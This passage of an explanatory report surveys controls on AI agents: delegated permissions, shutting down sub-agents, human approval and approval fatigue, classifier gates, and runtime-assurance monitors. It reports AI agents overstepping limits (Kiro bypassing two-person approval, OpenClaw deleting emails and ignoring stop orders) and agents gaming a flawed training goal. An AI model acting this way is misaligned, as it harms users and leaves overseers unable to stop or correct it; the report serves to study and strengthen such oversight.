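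where each A is the set of actions permitted at one step. Suppose the shop's manager may approve refunds of up to $500. The manager gives the message agent authority for up to $50 on the order under discussion, and the message agent asks the refund agent to pay $40 within the next five minutes. The software allows that payment. It would reject a request for $200, even though both the manager and the refund agent could pay that much, because the message agent could not.

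The software has to check this chain at every sensitive step, not just when the job begins. If the manager withdraws the permission midway, an agent that has already received it should lose it immediately. Ordinary access tokens handle this badly because their contents are fixed when the system issues them, and a long chain would need tokens nested inside one another. Ibrahim and Li instead evaluate the agent's identity and the current state of the whole chain at each request. They also define which resources an agent may touch, such as proposals but not budgets, because agents can come up with actions that nobody thought to list.

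The evidence for the scheme consists of mathematical proofs and speed tests on artificial data, so it doesn't show how much harm the scheme prevents in practice. Each check also takes time.

### Stopping every sub-agent

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents it has started. One might keep retrying failed refunds after the manager thinks all the agents are off. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass the shutdown signal to all its sub-agents. If those sub-agents have started others, the signal has to reach those as well.

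A crashed orchestrator can't pass on a signal, so it is safer for the harness to keep its own list of which agent started which, and to stop the whole branch itself. Reid and colleagues also suggest time limits, so that a forgotten sub-agent shuts down automatically, and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use. The harness can also cancel the sub-agents' credentials, which protects the payment system even if one of them keeps running.

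A sudden stop can leave work half done. If the harness shuts down the refund agent after the agent sends an instruction but before it records the reply, a restarted agent might repeat the original double refund unless it first asks the payment company what happened.

### When the job doesn't need a team

All these controls add work, and sometimes a team of agents is unnecessary. One of Kim, Gu and colleagues' benchmarks involved making objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent could look up the recipe, arrange the materials and craft the object in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the object, although only the third job was needed. Success on that benchmark was 50% lower, in relative terms, with a coordinator than with a single agent. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company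 filings and operations separately, a coordinator raised success by 81%.

Their most robust finding was that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The newest models they tested were from 2025. Stronger models will pass that threshold on more tasks, so a company that built a team of agents around an older model should check whether it still needs the team.

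Reid and colleagues advise considering a fixed workflow before using agents. In a fixed workflow, a program calls a model at set points and decides what happens next. *ToMAS* notes that one such pipeline achieved some of the best open-source results on a software-repair benchmark, at lower cost than competing agents. For the Sydney trip, a model could copy the destination and dates into a web form, the contractor could choose the airport, and ordinary software could book the ticket, so no second agent would have to guess what the contractor meant. A fixed workflow would cope less well if the conference changed cities, because someone would need to have planned for that change.

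Safety can also be a reason to divide the work. For example, the shop might have a temporary branch of its agent read an untrusted web page. This branch doesn't need a memory, credentials or the ability to start other agents.

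## Controls between AI systems and the people who supervise them

Many of the controls described so far depend on a person, such as the supervisor who approves large refunds or the clerk who checks payments against orders. These controls fail when people lack the information, time or authority to use them well.

### Four forms of human control

People can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch it and interrupt, take over the task, or review the work afterwards.

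| Form | What the person must see | What they must know | What they must be able to do | Time they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The effect of the action, and whether anyone can undo it | What the customer asked for and what the policy allows | Refuse, or ask for more information | Enough to check the facts before deciding |
| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now and plans to do next | What normal work looks like | Stop the agent at once | Enough to react before the damage happens |
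| Takeover | Which steps are finished, half finished or not started | How to do the job without the agent | Use the same systems under their own login | Enough to catch up before the next decision is due |
| Review afterwards | The software's record of each action, not just the agent's summary | What the result should have been | Reverse the action or make up for it | Enough to finish before the action becomes final |

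Time often rules out some of these. Nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, for example.

How well approval works depends on the information the request gives the approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information; some cases involved both. A request might, for example, state only that the agent is about to run a file called setup.py, which could contain any instructions.

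The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated part of a system, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

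Takeover is hard to rely on because it requires someone who has had little to do to act quickly and well. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months before it drove his car under a truck crossing the road. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on during that trip, his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

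### How many requests one person can review

If the shop grows to 20 agents that each send 12 approval requests an hour, it will have 240 requests to review every hour. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each request can handle 40 an hour, so the shop will need six reviewers working without pause.

In practice, six would be too few. Requests arrive in bursts, and people with no spare time never clear the backlog. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time to review, the average wait for a single reviewer is

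wait = (u × t) ÷ (2 × (1 − u)),

where t is the review time and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 60% of the time keeps requests waiting for just over a minute on average. At 90%, the wait is nearly seven minutes, and it grows without limit as u approaches 1. To keep everyone at 60%, the shop would need ten reviewers.

If only a tenth of the requests need review, the 24 that remain take 36 minutes, so one person is busy 60% of the time. But the other 216 now go ahead unseen, and safety depends on the rule that sorts them:

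share of dangerous requests stopped = P(rule sends it to a person) × P(person refuses | rule sends it).

Even a perfect reviewer can't stop a request that the rule lets through without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of such a rule, which the company built for its coding agent. Harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead automatically, and a classifier judges the riskier ones in two stages.

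| | Ordinary actions wrongly flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If the shop's requests resembled Anthropic's, the first stage would wrongly flag about 20 of its 240 requests an hour, few enough for one reviewer to check. The shop could skip the second stage and send everything the first one flags to a person. If that person refuses 80% of the dangerous requests they see, the shop stops 0.934 × 0.80 = 75% of all dangerous requests, compared with 66% using both stages. These estimates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on.

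The rule needs more than a low miss rate in a test. It must judge an action by what it does, however the agent words it, and it should add up related actions so that five refunds of $90 don't get past a $100 threshold. The agent should also be unable to get an action approved by arguing for it, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as a request to clean something up, as permission for a destructive command. Cases where permission is unclear should go to a person.

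### Whether people catch mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists did better but were still affected. Bengio and colleagues cite another experiment, with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Supervisors will therefore probably approve more if the "refuse" button opens a long form.

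People don't always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the general public and a group from the US Military Academy at West Point on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while a supervisor who clicks "approve" may never have formed an opinion.

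*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of them from before generative AI was common. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

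The newer evidence is similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the job, but other features of those experiments could explain this.

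These experiments mostly measured the quality of joint work, not the ability to catch a rare disaster. An AI may handle most refunds better than a clerk and still occasionally make a mistake that any clerk would spot. The results are a reason not to have clerks redo every decision, but they don't show that the shop can do without clerks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the supervisor's job. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail visibly, but they often missed faults in code that passed the available tests. They remained confident even when they missed these faults, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor measure of how well supervision is working.

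### Approving by habit

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a pattern known as *approval fatigue*.

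The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own code, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for many users. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assistant's task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm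 a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Yan didn't assign everyone in the rule-setting group at random, so the comparison is imperfect. People in both groups reported feeling in control.

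Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but only some interruptions are about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

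### Acting without asking, and asking needlessly

Two studies from late 2026 sorted the ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents departing from what their users expected, and sorted these into 23 categories. In 276 of these descriptions, the agent did something consequential or hard to reverse without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on.

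Wang and colleagues drew on two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it. Their 12 categories include these four, which can overlap:

| Failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 |
| People could see the problem but had no time to act | 60 |
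| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 |

In 54 of the 60 cases where people had no time to act, the system was working largely on its own. None of the 12 categories covers systems that ask people unnecessary questions, probably because such databases collect harmful events and an unnecessary question rarely causes harm.

Users are more likely to post on Reddit about a deleted folder than a tedious question, so the counts don't show that agents act without asking three times as often as they ask needlessly. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often posts described a failure and how many of the users had experienced it. The users expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated acting without asking as serious and needless questions as one of the least serious problems. Approval fatigue is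 a reason to take needless questions more seriously, because each one uses up attention that the user may need for the next dangerous request.

### The agent that could not be stopped from a phone

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small computer some distance away. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the harness apparently lost the instruction during *compaction*, which shortens earlier text to fit the conversation within what the model can read at once.

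Krebs on Security (2026) reported that when the agent began deleting emails, Yue ordered it to stop by instant message. It kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer to end the program. Wang and colleagues reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

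Yue's original instruction and her orders to stop were both text for the model to read. A message to a busy agent may wait until the current step finishes, and the model may carry on even after reading it. It is unclear which happened here, but a stop control shouldn't depend on when the model reads a message or whether it obeys.

A stop control needs its own channel to the harness or to the service the agent is using. For example, a button on Yue's phone could have ended the program on her computer or withdrawn the agent's access to her mail account. Withdrawing access is safer because it works even if the computer has lost its connection to the phone. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through an administrator or a second device. In one case, the police had to enter a flat and unplug a smart speaker that was playing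 loud music at two in the morning.

Someone should test the stop control while the agent is busy, since an idle agent may obey a message that a busy one would ignore. The rule about waiting for permission should also have been enforced in software. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue confirmed it, compaction could not have removed the rule.

### Giving supervisors a job they can do

The shop can save its reviewers' attention by sorting requests according to how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it.

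| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Correcting a product description: the agent acts, and a clerk checks a sample later | Emailing a customer about a delivery: the agent acts after a short delay |
| Serious | Taking a product off sale: the agent acts and alerts a supervisor at once | Refunding $2,000: a supervisor approves first |

Few requests may need approval on this basis. In almost a million tool calls that Anthropic examined, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, about two of the shop's 240 hourly requests would be irreversible. Anthropic used a model to classify the calls, with limited information about customers' systems, so the shop should count its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that each request also show the user whether the action can be undone.

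Users may spend their attention better on approving a plan than on approving each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Mittal and colleagues counted 763 cases in which an agent departed from the expected course of work, often from a plan the user had accepted. The harness should therefore block steps that fall outside an approved plan.

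The capacity calculation and the fall in refusals over long sessions are both reasons to limit reviewers' workload. The shop could cap the number of reviews per person per shift and make agents wait when the queue is full. Automatically approving unanswered requests would keep work moving, but requests would then go through without review when reviewers are busiest.

The shop also needs to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing. One method is to plant errors, as Anthropic did. The shop could mix 50 invented wrongful refunds into a month's requests and have software block their payment. If reviewers catch 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 67% to 89%. As in a test of the gate, the planted refunds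 should resemble the agents' real mistakes. They should also go through the sorting rule, or the test will miss errors that the rule never sends to a person.

Reviewers who spot a problem should be able to halt an agent without asking permission, and their organization shouldn't punish them if the halt turns out to be unnecessary. A target for requests handled per hour would discourage them from using this authority, since approving a request is usually quicker than investigating it.

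Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to judge the work. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. The shop could have clerks handle some refunds by hand every week. It could occasionally run a morning without agents, which would also let clerks practise taking over. It could then plant errors to check whether the practice helps clerks catch more of them.

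### When a supervisor only takes the blame

An employer may keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the shop gave all 240 requests an hour to one clerk, the clerk would have 15 seconds for each but could be blamed for every wrongful refund.

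Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm for a decision. If the company has a nominal supervisor, it can also excuse the decision by saying that a person approved it.

One reply is that the objection applies only to supervision that isn't real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for real human control: the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The clerk with 15 seconds per request fails the second condition, but the manager who set the workload may meet it. Wang and colleagues similarly place part of the responsibility on whoever configured the deployment.

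Planted errors can provide evidence in such a dispute. If the shop's tests show that its clerks catch 5% of planted wrongful refunds, the shop can't credibly claim that a particular clerk should have caught a real one. But a company that expects a bad result may avoid running the test, which is one argument for legal duties of oversight.

Companies still have reason to keep people involved in some decisions. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its classifier did far better than the testers. But if the shop can't give its clerks enough time to read requests or the authority to refuse them, it would be more honest to drop the approval step and call the refunds automatic, so that the managers who chose that arrangement have to answer for it.

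## Controls between AI and physical equipment or older automation

When an AI model operates machinery, the controls usually have to act without a person, within a fraction of a second, and leave the machine in a safe condition. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) covers 10 metres in half a second, so it can't wait for a supervisor to read an approval request. A collision also can't be undone, whereas a refund can be cancelled.

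### Interlocks, limits and shutdown systems

Suppose a factory lets an AI model run its boiler to save gas. The model chooses a water temperature, and an older automatic controller opens and closes the gas valve to reach it. Engineers can protect the boiler in several ways:

- An *interlock* makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. Here, the burner can't light until a fan has cleared leftover gas from the chamber.
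- An *operating limit* restricts the commands that the machine accepts. The older controller might accept only temperatures between 60 and 85 °C.
- An *independent shutdown system* cuts off the gas at 95 °C. It has its own thermometer, wiring and valve, so it still works if the model, the older controller or the main thermometer fails.

These controls resemble the software gates on an agent's tool calls, but an interlock can be a plain electrical switch, which has no software to misconfigure.

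Limits on the range of a setting may not prevent dangers that arise from timing. The designers of the older controller probably expected a person to change the temperature a few times a day. A model might change it every second and wear out the gas valve, even if every setting is within the permitted range. The factory would also need to limit how often the setting can change.

### Runtime assurance

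A car needs limits that change with its situation, because 20 m/s is safe on an empty road but deadly ten metres behind a stationary lorry. *Runtime assurance* applies such limits by checking each command as the machine runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The AI drives most of the time, but engineers add a backup controller simple enough to verify and a monitor that switches control between the two.

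The monitor carries out the AI's command only if the next state still allows the backup to bring the system to safety. Otherwise, it hands over to the backup. In symbols, let *s* be the current state, *u* the AI's command and *f*(*s*, *u*) the state that would follow. Let *R* be the set of states from which the backup can reach safety. The monitor permits *u* only if

*f*(*s*, *u*) ∈ *R*.

If the machine starts in *R*, every permitted command keeps it there. When the AI proposes a command that would move the machine out of *R*, the backup can take over in time because the machine is still in *R*. This holds however bad the AI's commands are. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they can replace the AI without verifying the new one. They also need a rule for returning control to the AI, such as waiting until the danger is well past. Without one, control may switch rapidly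 between the AI and the backup.

Testing the AI alone would rarely give the same confidence. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years for one machine.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends treating the AI parts of such systems as untrusted black boxes and using external guards to constrain them. It acknowledges that a guard may also need AI, since recognising a pedestrian is difficult without it. In that case, only part of the guard can have the simplicity that makes Simplex attractive.

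### A worked example: braking

Suppose the backup does nothing except brake in a straight line. Its stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m. The backup must act before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below that distance.

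Because the rule concerns the next state, the monitor has to predict slightly further ahead. If it checks ten times a second, the gap the car needs now depends on the AI's proposed action for the next tenth of a second.

| AI's command | Gap the car needs now |
|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 46.1 m |
| Hold the same speed | 45.3 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 44.6 m |

With 45 metres left, the monitor would let the AI brake gently but would take over if the AI tried to hold its speed. It would take over even if the AI had a good plan to steer around the obstacle, because the monitor's backup can only brake.

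The calculation also assumes that the monitor's numbers are correct. The next table shows what happens if the monitor acts at 43.3 metres and one of those numbers is wrong.

| Error | How far short of stopping the car is | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is 3 m closer than the sensor shows | 3.0 m | 6.0 m/s |
| The car is moving at 21 m/s, not 20 | 3.9 m | 6.9 m/s |
| The road is wet, and the car slows at 4 m/s², not 6 | 16.7 m | 11.5 m/s |

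A three-metre error leads to a collision at about 13 mph because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The backup would have to act at 69 metres to allow for all three errors together. That is safer, but the monitor would interrupt the AI much more often in ordinary traffic.

### When two systems give opposite orders

A machine with an AI controller and an older safety system may receive contradictory commands, so it needs a rule about which to follow. An unclear rule of this kind contributed to the mid-air collision near Überlingen, Germany.

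On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, their TCAS units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision.

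| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
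| 0 | The aircraft collide, both descending |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction.

The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU found that his order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS orders would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

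The danger was known before the collision. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a European safety bulletin in preparation when the aircraft collided, described an earlier incident in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of a collision-avoidance order. (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.) A letter from ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, quotes training guidance from 1997 that pilots should follow the system if it conflicts with the controller. But the BFU found the wider regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. No one in the Tupolev's cockpit mentioned that TCAS had priority.

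In October 2002 the BFU recommended that crews be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) contains such a rule, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* has a similar one. Pilots may disregard a TCAS order only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

In this accident, a rule that always favoured the controller would also have avoided the contradiction, but there are good reasons to favour TCAS. It coordinates the two aircraft, and it still works when the controller has overlooked them. It also had more recent information, since the Zurich radar could not have shown the controller that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision.

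A priority rule can still fail if one side doesn't know it applies. ICAO cites a rule that controllers must not redirect an aircraft once its pilot has reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Zurich controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended developing a link that would send TCAS orders to controllers automatically.

Engineers who connect an AI to older automation also have to choose how the machine handles conflicting commands from the two systems. For brakes, it could follow whichever command slows it more. That rule doesn't work for steering because neither left nor right is always more cautious, so engineers have to decide in advance which system has priority.

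### Switching one system off to avoid the conflict

A company can also avoid contradictory commands by disabling one of the systems. Uber did this with its self-driving test cars, one of which killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, learned of two reasons for turning it off: the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to rank two braking commands.

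The car was travelling at almost exactly the speed in the braking example. Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, over twice the distance the example car needs to stop. But the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was little more than 20 metres away.

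The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to give the software time to check for a false alarm and the human operator time to take over. In the braking example, an extra second raises the stopping distance from 43 to 63 metres. By the end of the delay, the software could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limits Uber had set. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

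Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, too late to stop within the example's 43 metres, but slowing down would have given her time to walk out of the way. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided it or slowed significantly before impact.

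The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities. It also blamed the company's weak safety culture and the operator's distraction, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The disabled automatic braking was one of several causes, but it mattered more because the other layers of protection were weak.

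Uber later resolved the original conflict by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on a rule that gives one system or the other priority, depending on the circumstances. Volvo's braking then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

A disabled safety system also contributed to the danger at Überlingen. Technicians were working on the Zurich radar that night, and a visual warning of conflicts between aircraft was unavailable. The controller didn't know this, because the screen didn't show that the warning was off. According to the BFU, the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time to separate the aircraft. If engineers have to switch off a safety system, they need to notify the people and machines that rely on it and put another control in its place.

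### Ranking controls by strength

Safety engineers commonly rank a control higher the less it depends on someone or something behaving correctly at the critical moment. The changes a company testing self-driving cars could make illustrate this ranking.

| Kind of control, strongest first | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Test on a closed track without pedestrians |
| Reduce the hazard | Drive more slowly |
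| Add an engineered safeguard | Keep independent emergency braking switched on |
| Rely on a procedure | Tell operators to watch the road |

Industrial versions usually end with protective equipment, such as helmets, which is little use to a passer-by who has none.

In Tempe, Uber had disabled an engineered safeguard and was relying heavily on a procedure. After the crash, it added a second operator, but it also took stronger measures, including lowering the maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25, according to the NTSB. In the braking example, the lower speed reduces the stopping distance from 43 metres to 16, regardless of what the software detects.

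Researchers at the University of York have proposed adapting this approach to general-purpose AI. The university's *New white paper* (2024) introduces their work by questioning whether "guardrails" is too simple an idea, and suggests drawing more specific controls from safety engineering. McDermid, Kester Clegg and their colleagues say developers should use a hierarchy of controls rather than rely on any single one, but that applying it to general-purpose AI needs further research.

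Engineered safeguards usually rank above human checks because they are more dependable. A mechanical stop on a robot arm, for example, blocks every movement past it. An AI-based filter resembles an engineered safeguard but is less dependable, because it blocks only the dangerous commands it recognises. A company that ranks its controls should therefore rank the filter by its measured performance, which could put it below a well-run human check.

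### When the monitor depends on machine learning

The braking guarantee is only as reliable as the monitor's information about the road. Even a perfectly verified stopping-distance monitor would have allowed the test car in Tempe to continue if it had relied on the predictions of Uber's software, which did not show the woman blocking the car's path until the last moments. The Volvo system was valuable partly because it had its own radar and camera.

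Two systems with separate sensors can still fail together if they misread the sensor data in the same way, as similar models often do. McDermid and colleagues name shared training data as a likely cause. If neither system's training data includes many people pushing bicycles at night, both may misread one. The backup therefore also needs different training data, or a simpler measurement that doesn't require identifying the obstacle.

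The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by US scientific advisers, considers a detector that recognises when a car is in conditions it was not designed for, such as fog. If that detector also uses machine learning, it will make mistakes too. Engineers can test it on unusual objects they have collected, but they can't confirm before deployment that those objects resemble the ones it will encounter.

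The National Academies recommend that each component report how uncertain it is, and that the system act more cautiously when uncertainty is high. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s would reduce the stopping distance in the example to 26 metres and give the cameras more time to identify the object. The stated uncertainty also has to be accurate. If the software predicts a set of places a pedestrian might go and is right 99% of the time, the monitor will protect the wrong stretch of road for one pedestrian in a hundred.

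*SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested a supervising layer on AI agents that ran a simulated solar-energy market. Each hour, an agent decided how much to pay in rewards and how much money to make available for trading. Some of the reported electricity exceeded what the solar panels could physically have produced, and an agent could increase trading by treating it as real.

The researchers added a language model that set limits on the agents' actions for each simulated day. When a warning signal, such as the share of impossible electricity, passed a threshold, the model also reviewed individual actions and could replace them with more cautious ones. Ordinary software kept these replacements within the market's rules. The agents were trained without this supervision, so any improvement had to come from it.

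The layer reduced some risks and left a record of every intervention, but it could not fully make up for a badly chosen training goal. When the researchers removed the penalty for using impossible electricity, agents learned to exploit it. One likely reason is that the layer restricts only single actions, so an agent with the wrong goal keeps pushing in the same harmful direction within those limits.

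The system Ou and colleagues tested offers weaker protection than Simplex because it had no verified backup that could take over, and its supervisor was itself a language model. Their result is a reason not to expect an added layer to repair a poorly trained controller, but it isn't evidence against runtime assurance with a verified backup.

### False alarms and machines that cannot stop

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm in one check in 100,000, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every three hours. For this to happen only once in 1,000 hours, the false alarm rate would have to be one in 36 million checks. Unnecessary braking is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind, and it gives people a reason to switch the monitor off.

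Uber tried to solve this problem with its one-second delay. The NTSB accepted that such a delay can be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with not braking hard once a crash was certain. Uber later removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in false alarms at its new, lower speed. False alarms may increase at 45 mph, where the software has to react to objects much further away.

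A compromise is to brake gently while checking the alarm. In the example, braking at 2 m/s² for one second before braking at the full 6 m/s² stops the car in 56 metres, compared with 63 if it waits that second without braking. If the alarm proves false, the passengers feel only a mild slowdown.

Braking works as a backup because a stationary car is usually safe, though not on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Some machines have no equivalent. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and at Überlingen both aircraft would have stayed on a collision course if their crews had done nothing. A detector designed not to operate in fog is useful before a car leaves the garage but much less so once the car is moving at 20 m/s.

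When a machine can't safely be switched off, its backup has to keep doing the job, perhaps less well, until someone can take over. If an AI adjusted a hospital ventilator, switching off the ventilator would leave the patient without air. A simple backup could supply breaths at a fixed rate, but that might suit the patient for only a few minutes. Which states are safe would then depend on how quickly a nurse could reach the bed, so the hospital would have to consider its staffing when identifying them.

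## Controls between systems run by different organisations

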